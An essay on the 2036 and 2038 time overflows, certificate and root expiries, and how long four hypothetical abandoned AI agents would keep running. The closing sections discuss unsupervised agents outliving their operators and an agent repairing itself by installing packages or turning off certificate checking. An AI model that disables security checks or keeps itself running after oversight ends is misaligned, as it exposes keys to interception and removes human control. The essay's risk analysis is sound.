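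The simplest clients skip the subtraction of clocks. They take the server's number and subtract 2,208,988,800, the number of seconds between 1900 and 1970. With 32-bit arithmetic this still gives the right answer just after the rollover, since

0 − 2,208,988,800 + 2³² = 2,085,978,496,

which is the correct Unix time for 7 February 2036. With 64-bit arithmetic nothing wraps around, and the result is −2,208,988,800, or 1 January 1900. A short script of this kind can therefore fail in 2036 on a modern server and keep working on an old 32-bit board until 2038.

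NTP cannot repair the Unix overflow either. A clock that jumps from 2038 back to 1901 is wrong by exactly 2³² seconds, the length of one NTP era, so the client calculates an offset of zero and makes no correction. For the same reason, a 32-bit time server whose clock reads 1901 would still send correct timestamps, provided that its software keeps running after the jump.

*Network Time Protocol Version 5* (Lichvar and Mizrahi, 2026) proposes a format that includes the era number, which would remove the ambiguity for about 35,000 years. It was still an IETF draft in July 2026. A server that supports several versions answers in the version the client used, so existing clients would still receive packets without an era number.

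### Where the 32-bit limit sits

A 32-bit processor can keep working after 2038. The electronics magazine Silicon Chip designed a clock around the Pico W, a cheap 32-bit board, and explains that the board counts microseconds in 64 bits. The magazine expects the clock to work until 2106, because the NTP library passes it the time as an unsigned 32-bit number. A 64-bit machine can still fail in 2038 if its programs or stored data use 32-bit time.

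| Place | Example | Last date it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 32-bit Linux before version 5.6 | 19 January 2038 |
| Compiled program | A 32-bit Linux program built in the usual way before 2020 | 19 January 2038 |
| File system | ext3, and ext4 with the smallest file records | 19 January 2038 |
| File system | HFS+ on older Macs | February 2040 |
| File system | FAT32, common on memory cards | End of 2107 |
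| Database | TIMESTAMP columns in MySQL 8.0 | 19 January 2038 |
| Network protocol | NTP up to version 4 | 7 February 2036, within one era |
| Network protocol | Version 3 of NFS, which shares files between machines | February 2106 |

Each entry needs its own repair. Changing a database column doesn't fix the program that reads it, and installing a new kernel doesn't change the records on an old disk. ext4 can store dates until 2446, but only if its record for each file is larger than 128 bytes. XFS, another Linux file system, can store dates until 2486 with an optional feature added in Linux 5.10.

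Windows stores time as a 64-bit count of 100-nanosecond units since 1601. Microsoft's compilers have used 64-bit Unix time by default since 2005, though programmers could still choose the 32-bit version in 32-bit programs.

### Why a newer kernel does not repair an old program

A compiler decides how many bytes a program sets aside for the time. Huston (2026), in *The Last Time*, notes that a program compiled for 32-bit time still expects a 32-bit answer when it runs on a 64-bit kernel. The reason lies in how the two exchange data:

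1. When somebody builds the program, the compiler reserves four bytes for each time value, often with other data immediately after them.
2. To learn the time, the program makes a numbered request to the kernel, and the kernel writes the answer into those four bytes.
3. If a newer kernel wrote eight bytes there, it would overwrite the neighbouring data. It therefore has to go on answering the old request with four bytes.
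4. The kernel's developers add a second request with an eight-byte answer. Only programs that know of it can use it.

Somebody therefore has to recompile the program with a C library that supports the new request. The C library is the shared code through which most programs request services from the kernel. Every library that passes times to the program has to change too, because otherwise one side would use eight bytes for a time and the other four.

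| Software | Version | Date | Change for 32-bit systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetBSD | 6.0 | October 2012 | 64-bit time. Old programs still run, with the old limit |
| OpenBSD | 5.5 | May 2014 | 64-bit time. Old programs may stop working at once |
| musl, a small C library for Linux | 1.2.0 | February 2020 | 64-bit time in newly compiled programs |
| Linux kernel | 5.6 | March 2020 | Full support for requests with 64-bit time |
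| glibc, the most common C library on Linux | 2.34 | August 2021 | 64-bit time if the programmer turns it on |
| Debian | 13 | August 2025 | Packages for 32-bit ARM processors rebuilt with 64-bit time |

Debian kept 32-bit time in its packages for 32-bit PCs, because people now use them mainly to run old programs that would stop working if the packages switched to 64-bit time. Linux has always used 64-bit time on 64-bit processors.

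Many products have kernels older than Linux 5.6. The maker of a 32-bit Linux router or camera from 2019 would have to port the whole system to a newer kernel and then rebuild every program on it.

### Failures before 2038

A program that calculates dates in the future fails as soon as one of those dates passes the limit. If it looks *L* seconds ahead, it fails from Unix time

2,147,483,647 − L.

AOLserver, a web server from AOL, hit the 32-bit Unix time limit in May 2006. Its designers wanted certain database requests never to time out, so they set a time-out of one billion seconds, almost 32 years. From 13 May 2006, the current time plus the time-out exceeded the limit, so the time-out appeared to lie in the past and the software crashed. Operators had to set a shorter time-out.

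Oracle Access Management, which handles logins for companies, had a similar fault. One version from 2009 stored a user's display preferences in a cookie set to last 500 million seconds. On 17 March 2022 the cookie's end date passed the 32-bit limit and some searches began to fail. Oracle issued a patch on 6 April, when the version was almost thirteen years old, but an unattended copy would still have the fault.

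| How far ahead the program looks | Example | Fails from |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 seconds | AOLserver's time-out | 13 May 2006 |
| 30 years | The end of a mortgage | January 2008 |
| 500,000,000 seconds | Oracle's cookie | 17 March 2022 |
| 10 years | A company's private certificate | January 2028 |
| 1 year | An annual subscription | January 2037 |
| 47 days | A website's certificate | December 2037 |

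In December 2026 the 32-bit Unix time overflow is a little over eleven years away, so any 32-bit program that calculates dates further ahead than that should already have failed. Some may have failed without anyone connecting the fault with 2038.

Certificates can cause problems before the 2038 overflow. The root certificate ISRG Root X2 expires in 2040. A program that converted this date into a signed 32-bit count of seconds would get a date in 1904 and might treat the root as expired. Libraries that compare dates in 64 bits, or year by year, avoid the problem.

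### Tests with the clock set forward

Security researchers Trey Darley and Pedro Umbelino founded the volunteer Epochalypse Project to find out which systems will fail and get them repaired. In *Time Integrity & Epoch Rollover Risk*, the project expects some systems to be unharmed and only some of the failures to be catastrophic. It considers the risk greatest where equipment runs for 10 to 30 years and updates are slow or impossible.

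The basic test is to set a device's clock to just before the overflow and watch what happens. SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem* reports that Umbelino has confirmed effects on cars, routers, printers, smart televisions, alarms, smartwatches and e-book readers. The article doesn't name the models or describe most of the failures, so the list is weak evidence of how many products of each kind would stop working.

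The most detailed published cases involve automatic tank gauges, which measure fuel and detect leaks at petrol stations. *CVE-2025-55067* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the TLS4B gauge, whose name is unrelated to the encryption protocol. When the gauge's clock passes the limit, it goes back to 13 December 1901. Logins then fail, the history disappears from view, and leak detection is disrupted. *ICSA-25-296-03* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reported that the maker, Veeder-Root, knew of the fault and would provide a fix.

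A second maker, Dover Fueling Solutions, had already released a fix for its ProGauge MagLink consoles. The consoles fail on Unix times beyond a certain point, which can cause login errors and put the device out of service, according to CISA's *Dover Fueling Solutions ProGauge MagLink LX4 Devices* (2025). Version 4.20.3 or 5.20.3, depending on the model, corrects this. A console without the update will still fail in 2038.

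In *Forward to the Past*, Umbelino (2026) also tries to count exposed systems from outside. He works for Bitsight, a security company that collects data about machines on the internet.

- Of about 1.5 million public NTP servers in his sample, roughly 200,000 revealed enough about themselves to assess. Almost 60% of those were running 32-bit operating systems.
- About 900,000 web servers identify themselves as Apache on Debian. From the age of their versions, he estimates that about 76,000 are 32-bit.
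- About 500,000 devices use Boa, a small web server for cameras, routers and similar products. Nobody has maintained it officially since 2005, and it almost always runs on 32-bit systems.
- Between 5,000 and 10,000 tank gauges are reachable over the internet. He suspects that most of them have the fault.

These are counts of systems that are probably exposed. The NTP figure is the least representative, because about 87% of the servers didn't reveal enough to assess, and old software may well reveal more than new software. A 32-bit system may also already use 64-bit time, or may not depend on the date. But Umbelino could see only internet-facing systems, and he thinks most of the vulnerable ones may not be connected.

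ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, opened a work item on these overflows in December 2025. Its technical paper *Global coordination requirements for 2038-class rollover events* (2026), edited by Darley and Umbelino, argues that engineers have to test equipment where it operates, because remote scans and laboratory simulations cannot settle how a system will behave. The paper's example is Ariane 5, the rocket lost on its first flight in 1996 when its guidance software tried to fit a number into a field that was too small. In *LS on SG17 agreement on XSTP.epoch* (2026), a statement sent to the IETF, the ITU group behind the paper asked where the resources would come from while the same industry was moving to post-quantum cryptography and adapting to AI.

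### Setting the clock from outside

An attacker who can set a device's clock can trigger the 2038 overflow early. Ordinary NTP packets have no protection against forgery, so somebody on the route can send a false time, and cheap equipment can imitate GPS signals. Some devices let anybody on the network change the time without a password. In Bitsight's laboratory, Umbelino used false NTP and GPS signals to crash systems, corrupt their logs and lock users out. He therefore wants makers to treat the overflow as a security vulnerability, with a public identifier and a severity score, as CISA did with both tank gauges. CISA knew of no public attacks on either.

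The Dover consoles show how little an attacker may need. They had a default administrator password that owners could not change by normal means, and the secret that protected logins was the same in every copy of the firmware. Anyone who gained access could set the date.

An attacker can also reach a device through its time servers. Many devices get their time only from the volunteer NTP Pool. *On Borrowed Time* (Beverly and Rye, 2026) studies how robust the pool is against an attacker who tries to monopolise its answers.

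The Epochalypse Project cautions that attackers can't push every system's clock to 2038. The original NTP program normally stops if the time appears to be off by more than 1,000 seconds, but its usual start-up option allows one larger correction, so the risk can be greatest at a restart. Clients can also compare several servers. Network Time Security, a newer addition to NTP, authenticates the server's answers, but it begins with a TLS handshake, which a device whose clock already reads 1901 could not complete.

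### What is likely to remain in 2038

Predictions differ mostly over how much old equipment will still be running. APNIC's *15 years to the end of the world as Unix knows it* (2023) argues that the problem occurs only in old 32-bit software, and that phones, televisions and home devices will have moved to 64 bits by 2038. Umbelino reports that many smart televisions are vulnerable now, and cites a projection that 32-bit designs will hold 44% of their market in 2026, mainly in embedded controllers. Huston expects little disruption if operators prepare well in advance, a condition that unmaintained equipment does not meet.

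Few ordinary servers are still 32-bit. Debian's statistics, which come from users who volunteer them, put 32-bit systems at around 3%, and 64-bit systems overtook them in 2012. Most of the remaining 32-bit machines will probably have worn out by 2038. On a 64-bit server, the most likely sources of faults are things like a 32-bit program without source code, an old file system or a database column that nobody has converted to 64 bits.

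Machines that run language models are safer still. A 32-bit program can address only 2³² bytes of memory, about 4.3 billion. A model with eight billion weights fills four billion bytes even at four bits per weight, which leaves almost nothing for the rest of the program. Nvidia also stopped supporting 32-bit operating systems in its new graphics drivers in 2018. A computer with a graphics processor and a local model of useful size is therefore almost certainly 64-bit, and its system clock will pass January 2038 normally. The 2036 overflow could still affect it if a badly written NTP client sets that clock.

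An agent on a small board is less certain to keep running. A program that only calls a hosted model needs little memory, so it can run on a 32-bit system, such as an older Raspberry Pi with Debian 12 or earlier. It would lose its TLS connections in January 2038 unless somebody had reinstalled the system. The same board should keep working with the 32-bit ARM version of Debian 13, as long as none of its programs comes from an older build.

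Embedded controllers are the largest group and the hardest to estimate. Many never use the date or only measure elapsed time, and these may be unaffected. Those that keep a calendar, check certificates or write logs are at risk if they use 32-bit time, and manufacturers still sell such devices. Time servers also belong to this group. In August 2021, all but one of Meinberg's LANTIME product lines used 32-bit hardware, and the company was still working on firmware to keep them running past 2038. Umbelino estimates that replacing just 50,000 tank gauges would take three to six years and cost $1 billion to $1.8 billion, because specialists have to visit each site and have each installation inspected.

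## Which of these failures would stop an abandoned agent

The overflow of 2038 should leave most machines that run language models working, because nearly all of them are 64-bit. Other failures will reach an abandoned agent much sooner, and whether they stop it depends on what it needs from other people's servers. Four imaginary agents show the difference:

- Agent A runs in a container on a rented server and calls a hosted model. It identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that the provider gave its operator.
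- Agent B runs a local model on a computer with a graphics processor. It searches and reads the web with a browser, command-line programs and Python scripts.
- Agent C is the same as B but also runs a public website, with a Let's Encrypt certificate that a program on the machine renews.
- Agent D runs a local model on a computer with no network connection.

All four operators leave on 5 December 2026. The software is current that day, with 64-bit Linux, OpenSSL 3.5 and an up-to-date trust store. After that, nothing on the machines updates itself, nobody rebuilds A's container image, and automatic payments cover the bills. Many real machines install their own updates, which can postpone some of the dates below by years.

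### What each failure does to each agent

Dates from 2030 onwards are estimates based on the plans and rules of CAs and browser makers.

| Failure | A: hosted model | B: local model and web | C: B with a website | D: no network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website's certificate expires because the renewal program has stopped | No effect | No effect | Removes part, March 2027 | No effect |
| Provider retires the model | Stops it, probably by 2028 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
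| GlobalSign's oldest root expires (January 2028) | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Renewal job runs only every 60 days | No effect | No effect | Removes part, April 2028 | No effect |
| DNS root key changes again (about 2029) | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Servers move to roots that the agent lacks | Stops it, about 2030 | Removes part, about 2030 | Removes part, about 2030 | No effect |
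| Roots that the agent has expire | Stops it, 2035 | Removes part, 2035 | Removes part, 2035 | No effect |
| Servers refuse RSA and elliptic curves | Stops it, no date set | Removes part, no date set | Removes part, no date set | No effect |
| Servers refuse TLS 1.2 and older | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| NTP, Unix and GPS counters overflow (2036 to 2038) | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

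The DNS row assumes that A, B and C use a resolver that somebody else maintains, or stay switched on long enough to learn the new key. The last row assumes that no 32-bit program or badly written NTP client is left on the machine. If B ran on Windows with its updates paused, it would also lose access to Windows Update in May or June 2027.

### Agent A: which roots the model providers use

Agent A can do nothing useful without its model, so it depends on one TLS connection. The providers have not settled on one CA for it. CAs record new website certificates in public logs, and ct-radar, a service that searches those logs, lists 1,198 certificates for api.openai.com and the names beneath it. One page of the list shows fifteen that were valid in May 2026, none of them for api.openai.com itself. Let's Encrypt issued six, Google Trust Services (Google's own CA) three and GlobalSign three. The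 other three carry the name of a Polish company, which may be a labelling error.

Users of OpenAI's forum have noticed certificate changes at the API's main address. In an early thread, *SSL*, one user found that the API's certificate chain ended at the Baltimore CyberTrust Root, which expired in May 2025. Another wrote in *ASP issue* that OpenAI had switched from Let's Encrypt's certificates to Google's. If both were right, the API has relied on at least three families of roots. A program that trusted only the root in use when it was installed would have failed at the first change. An ordinary trust store contains well over a hundred roots, so most clients would have kept working.

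Anthropic has also used more than one CA. A separate ct-radar listing for api.anthropic.com shows four certificates that expired in mid-2025, two from Let's Encrypt and two from Google, and no current one. A provider with valid certificates from two CAs can switch between them without warning its customers.

Google serves its Gemini models from an address under googleapis.com. Google planned to move this domain to an intermediate certificate called WE1 in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Google notice that a user copied into the home-automation forum thread *Google changes. Implications for HA?*. Google's root certificate GTS Root R4 signed WE1, according to *GAM Support for Google's WE1 Intermediate CA & ECDSA Transition* (Lee, 2026).

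| Provider | CAs seen at its addresses | Roots probably behind them | Roots expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Let's Encrypt, Google, GlobalSign (2026) | ISRG Root X1 and X2, GTS Root R1 and R4, GlobalSign's roots | 2035 and 2040, June 2036, 2028 to 2046 |
| Anthropic | Let's Encrypt, Google (2025) | ISRG Root X1 and X2, GTS Root R1 and R4 | 2035 and 2040, June 2036 |
| Google | Google (2026) | GTS Root R4 | June 2036 |

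When Google set up its CA, it gave 22 June 2036 as the end date of GTS Root R1 (Google, 2017). *Google Trust Services*, Wilson's report in Mozilla's bug tracker, gives the same date for GTS Root R4.

### When one of those roots expires

The next expiry that concerns Google's certificates is that of a GlobalSign root on 28 January 2028 (GlobalSign, 2025), and it should not affect A. Google's own roots were too new for many old devices, so Google Trust Services arranged a cross-sign from GlobalSign, whose root dates from 1998 and was one of the oldest still in wide use (Hurst, 2021). Google Trust Services' *March 2025* (2025) gives two example chains. The longer one runs from the website's certificate through the intermediate WR1 and the cross-signed GTS Root R1 to the GlobalSign root. The shorter one stops at GTS Root R1, which clients from before 2018 may lack.

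The same arrangement failed for many clients in September 2021, when the root behind Let's Encrypt's cross-sign expired. Agent A has GTS Root R1 and R4 in its trust store, and OpenSSL 3.5 checks that store before following the server's certificates any further, so it will stop at Google's root and never reach the expired one. Clients without Google's roots will lose access, and so may clients with OpenSSL 1.0.2 if their stores still contain the GlobalSign root.

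The roots that A relies on expire in 2035 and 2036. Even then, A loses access to its model only if the provider's certificate chain leads to an expired root and to no unexpired root that A has. GlobalSign's newest website roots, for example, run until March 2046, so a provider that moved to one of them would keep A connected for another ten years.

### When a provider moves to a root that A lacks

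This is more likely to happen first, because browsers will stop trusting Google's GTS roots in 2031, five years before the roots expire. Google needs replacements by then, and A will never receive them. A could still connect through the cross-sign that Google requires from an old root to its replacement, but only while the provider's servers send it. The date in the table comes from Let's Encrypt's plan to make chains that end at its own newest roots the default in about 2030. Google offered its GlobalSign cross-sign for years, so a provider that uses Google's CA may keep A connected until 2036.

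Google does not promise this, and tells developers that its certificate chains "cannot be considered static" and that the certificate type may change at any time. It expects to support Merkle Tree Certificates, which Agent A could not check. It also recommends that clients update their list of roots at least twice a year. Agent A will stop meeting that recommendation in June 2027, but it will probably keep connecting for years afterwards.

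In 2021 Microsoft's Azure services changed from one DigiCert root certificate to another, DigiCert Global Root G2. Red Hat's *TLS connection fails connecting to services hosted on ARO domains* traces later failures to proxies and firewalls that checked certificates on the client's behalf and lacked the new root. An agent on a company network can therefore lose access to its model because a proxy or firewall it doesn't control has an old trust store.

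### Which trust store the providers' libraries use

Most agents call a hosted model through the provider's own library. According to *OpenAI Python SDK 3.0.0*, a thread on the company's forum, OpenAI's Python library switched in August 2026 from the certifi package's list of root certificates to the operating system's. The new version doesn't run on Python 3.9 or older, so somebody with an old system can't simply install it. Anthropic's Python library has long used httpx, an HTTP client whose default list in 2025 was certifi's. The two companies' JavaScript libraries leave the connection to the program that runs them, usually Node.js, which normally uses its own bundled list.

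OpenAI's change matters a lot on an ordinary server, because automatic security updates can replace the operating system's list but don't touch a copy of certifi inside a Python project. It makes no difference in A's container, where all three lists stay as they were when the image was built.

A developer can also supply a shorter list of trusted roots. Lee maintains GAM, a command-line program for administrators of Google's business services. GAM needs to reach only Google and GitHub, so it trusts only the roots that Google publishes and those of Let's Encrypt. Lee shows that it refuses a connection to ssl.com, even though that site's certificate is valid. An agent built the same way would stop as soon as its provider chose a CA not on its list.

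### Keys, logins and retired models

An agent's API key may have no end date, but other ways of logging in do. The reference for OpenAI's Python library shows one program that identifies itself with a client certificate, which expires unless something renews it, and another that uses short-lived tokens from Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. Kubernetes replaces those tokens automatically, but a cluster set up with kubeadm, a common installation tool, has its own certificates, which last one year. Kubeadm renews them when somebody upgrades the cluster. If nobody does, the cluster may stop supplying tokens, and the agent would then lose access to its model even though the provider has changed nothing.

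The provider's move to post-quantum cryptography might also end A's access. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Cloud Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone* reports that Google Cloud aims to protect recorded traffic by the end of 2027 and signatures by the end of 2028. None of them has announced that it will refuse older clients, and A's OpenSSL supports the new key exchange. A is more exposed if a provider cancels old API keys after migrating, as Cloudflare advises operators to do with passwords and tokens.

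Model retirement will probably come before any of these failures. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, sixteen months after its release, so the model that A was calling in December 2026 will probably be gone by 2028. An agent that requests a model by a general name, which the provider can redirect to a successor, may keep working after the original model is retired.

### Agent B: websites disappear one at a time

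Agent B's model needs no connection, so a certificate failure reaches it only as an error message from one of its tools. If a search fails or a page won't load, the model can try another source.

How quickly an abandoned agent loses access to websites depends on how often they renew their certificates. On 12 November 2026, DigiCert was due to start issuing website certificates from its "G5" roots by default, because Chrome limits each CA to two roots. DigiCert advises anybody who manages a trust store to add the new roots. B's list is recent enough to include them, but a similar agent abandoned in 2020, before those roots existed, would lose access to each DigiCert website at its first renewal after the change, unless the site also sent a cross-signed root.

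DigiCert says its new certificates last at most 199 days, so the last ones from the old roots will expire by about 30 May 2027, except those of customers who arranged to stay on the old roots. From early 2029 the limit will be 46 days. A change of roots now takes half a year to spread through a CA's customers, but it could take about six weeks when B faces the same problem around 2030.

A website's CA may change without its owner's involvement. Many sites leave their certificates to Cloudflare, which obtains them from Let's Encrypt, Google or SSL.com and also uses Sectigo for backup certificates, according to Cloudflare's *Certificate authorities*. B needs the right roots for all of these CAs, or it may lose access to a site when the site's CA changes.

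Some of B's tools will also fail to reach sites that others can open. *Why can’t Python connect to example.com?*, by the programmer alexwlchan, describes a case from 2026 in which Python could open other websites but not example.com, while a browser could open it. Cloudflare had moved the site to a chain that led to AAA Certificate Services, the root that Sectigo had once used to keep old clients working after the AddTrust expiry. Certifi no longer included that root. The server had apparently failed to send the intermediates that led to a newer one, and a browser can fetch missing certificates but Python can't.

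With the January 2025 version of certifi, alexwlchan could open the page, but with the version from late April 2025 the connection failed. When certifi dropped the old root that spring, Python programs that called Shopify, a platform for online shops, began to fail within a day or two, although nobody had changed their code. According to *SSL Certificate Verification Failed When Calling Webhooks API from Server*, the developers who reported this ran their programs in containers, and going back to the older certifi fixed the problem. An agent that nobody had touched since January 2025 would still have been able to connect.

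So B loses websites in an unplanned order, and its browser may lose access to a site years before or after its command line does. Losing its search service would do the most damage, because B could no longer find pages that it may still be able to open. After losing access to every website, it could still answer questions from its weights and any files on the disk.

### Agent C: what an expired certificate stops

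If C's renewal program stops working just after the operator leaves, a 90-day certificate from that week will expire in early March 2027. A certificate that the operator bought by hand from DigiCert on 5 December could last until 22 June. Once either certificate expires, visitors see a browser warning, which they can't click through if the site has previously told their browsers to require a valid certificate. Programs that call C's website, such as a payment service that reports completed orders, normally get an error and give up.

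The expired certificate affects only connections that other people make to C. When C opens a connection, it checks the other server's certificate, so C can still read the web, send messages through a mail provider and post on other people's websites. Its web server still answers over plain HTTP, but a typical site redirects visitors to the encrypted address, where their browsers show a warning. Some of the machines in Jose, Saidi and Gasser's scan had been in this state for more than three years.

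C's renewal program should keep working under the shorter certificate lifetimes of 2027 and 2028 unless it runs only every 60 days. Let's Encrypt advises operators to set up monitoring that warns them when a renewal fails, but C has nobody to read the warning.

The trust store can also bring the website down. To renew its certificate, C has to connect to Let's Encrypt's server over TLS and check the server's certificate. If that server stops sending a chain that ends at ISRG Root X1, C can no longer renew, and its website fails within 45 days. Let's Encrypt has good reason to keep its renewal server reachable for old clients, so this may happen later than the general change of roots. But in 2021 it closed the first version of ACME, and renewal programs that knew only that version stopped working.

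C's website would probably last longer behind Cloudflare, which obtains and renews the certificate that visitors see. The connection between Cloudflare and C's own server also uses a certificate, but Cloudflare has a setting that accepts an expired one. The website would then depend mainly on the Cloudflare account, the domain's registration and a working payment method. Some visitors' software will reject a valid certificate whatever C does. For example, Cloudflare warns that the payment gateway Redsys does not accept certificates from Let's Encrypt.

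### Agent D: nothing outside to expire

D makes no outside connections and doesn't rely on anyone else's certificates, so almost none of the failures since 1999 could affect it. The remaining risks come from what the operator put on the machine. A home-made certificate protecting the link between the agent program and the model may expire after one year or ten. A commercial program may check its licence against the clock. A kubeadm cluster's certificates last one year even if it is offline, and after they expire the cluster may not be able to restart a container that crashes.

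D's clock drifts, and if its backup battery fails, a power cut can reset it to a date years in the past. Its logs would then show the wrong dates and a scheduled task might run on the wrong day, but the model would go on producing text. D will most likely run until a disk, fan or power supply fails.

### The case that expiry limits an abandoned agent's life

Hardly anyone seems to have published an argument about certificates and abandoned agents in particular. The closest is a blog post by kody-w on "graceful abandonment", which means designing a system to be harmless or useful after its operator leaves. The post recommends that designers use expiry as a safety measure and issue credentials that last days instead of months, on the grounds that an abandoned system with 24-hour tokens becomes inert within a day, whereas one with annual tokens can run for a year without oversight. It also warns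 that an abandoned agent with a working API key keeps making requests, running up costs and publishing things that nobody reviews.

The argument extends to dates that other people choose. An agent like A needs its model, its key, its container system and its payment method all at once, and losing any one of them is enough. Suppose it has five such dependencies, and each has a 10% chance of breaking in any year if nobody attends to it. The chance that all five survive for *t* years is

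(0.9)⁵ᵗ,

which is 59% after one year and 7% after five. The numbers are made up, and real failures aren't independent, but the product falls quickly for any plausible values. Maintained software faces the same risks and survives because somebody repairs it.

Certificates and roots are also being replaced more often. Website certificates will last 47 days in 2029, browsers drop roots after 15 years, and DigiCert will replace its intermediates about once a year from October 2027. These replacements can cause failures even when nothing has expired. In *Generation Y rollout*, a thread on Let's Encrypt's forum, the operator of a large fleet of connected devices asked for the old, shorter chain because the new one had a fourth certificate, which exceeded many devices' memory limits. The operator couldn't easily fix the devices remotely. One reply advised installing roots from more than one CA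 in any such device, since a root might need replacing at any time, and adding a private root under the operator's control as a backup. An abandoned agent would have these safeguards only if its operator had set them up beforehand.

### The case that it seldom will

Much abandoned software still updates itself. Ubuntu servers, for example, install security updates automatically by default, and those can include new roots. Debian and Ubuntu normally fetch packages over plain HTTP and check the distribution's signature on them, so a stale trust store doesn't block its own replacement. Ubuntu 24.04 gets only five years of standard support, until 2029, and a machine doesn't normally move to the next release unless somebody upgrades it. The trust store would then be frozen in 2029 instead of 2026, and could easily keep working into the late 2030s. This helps A only if the operator ran the agent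 directly on the server or set something up to rebuild the container.

Software can also ignore certificate failures. In the *SSL* thread, users who couldn't get OpenAI's library past a company proxy edited one line of it to turn certificate checking off. The library then worked, though it printed many warnings. An expired certificate would no longer stop such a program, but anyone between it and the provider could read its API key. Many of the consumer devices that Paracha and Mandalari tested accepted bad certificates without being modified.

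Companies also have commercial reasons to keep supporting old clients. Google paid for a GlobalSign cross-sign so that old devices would accept its certificates. DigiCert let some customers keep issuing from its first generation of roots until browsers removed those roots in April 2026. It still offers certificates from other old roots to customers whose devices need them, although Chrome and Firefox reject these certificates. AWS dropped TLS 1.0 from its main APIs only after almost all its customers had moved off it. An abandoned agent benefits from this continued support if it resembles a paying customer's old program.

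An agent may also repair itself, which a camera or a petrol-station gauge can't do. An agent with a command line and permission to install software can update its own packages with the commands a person would use. It can read an error such as "unable to get local issuer certificate", look up the cause, and either install a newer list of root certificates or turn off certificate checking.

Agent A could do this only before its connection broke. Once the provider's certificate fails the check, A can't reach its model to work out what is wrong. B has its model on the same machine, so it can investigate after the failure, using whichever websites still load. Any repair Agent A makes inside its container also disappears if something recreates the container from the old image.

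### How the two cases weigh against each other

The case for a limit is strong for A and weak for B and D. A will probably stop within a few years, but a retired model or a cancelled key is more likely to stop it than a root certificate. The root certificate's date is around 2030 at the earliest and could be 2036 or later. B keeps running but becomes less useful over a decade or more. C loses visitors, possibly only some of them. If any of these agents notices the problem in time and has permission to fix it, the table's dates for roots and renewals no longer apply to it.

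The estimate for A depends on the age of its container image. An agent set up in December 2026 from an image built in 2020 would already lack some of the root certificates that websites are moving to. It might fail years earlier than the estimate in the table, while an agent set up the same month from a newer image kept working.

The short-lived credentials that kody-w proposes would be a firmer limit, but only if a person has to renew them. The Kubernetes tokens in OpenAI's reference expire quickly, but the cluster replaces them automatically, so an abandoned agent that uses them would keep its access for as long as the cluster ran.
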